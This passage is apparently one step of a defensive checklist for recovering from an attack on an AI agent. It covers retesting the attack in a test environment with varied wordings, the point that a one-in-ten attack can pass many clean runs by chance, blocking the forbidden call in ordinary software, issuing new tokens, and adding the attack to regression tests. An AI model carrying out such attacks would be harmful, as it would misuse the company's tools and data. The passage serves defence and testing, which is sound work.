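6. **Retest before restoring access.** Repeat the attack in the test environment with marked data, then try different wordings. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so a series of clean runs is not enough to show that the model now resists it. The testers should also make the forbidden call directly and confirm that ordinary software blocks it. The agent can then return with new tokens, and the attack should join the tests that the company runs before every change to the model, its instructions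 or its tools.
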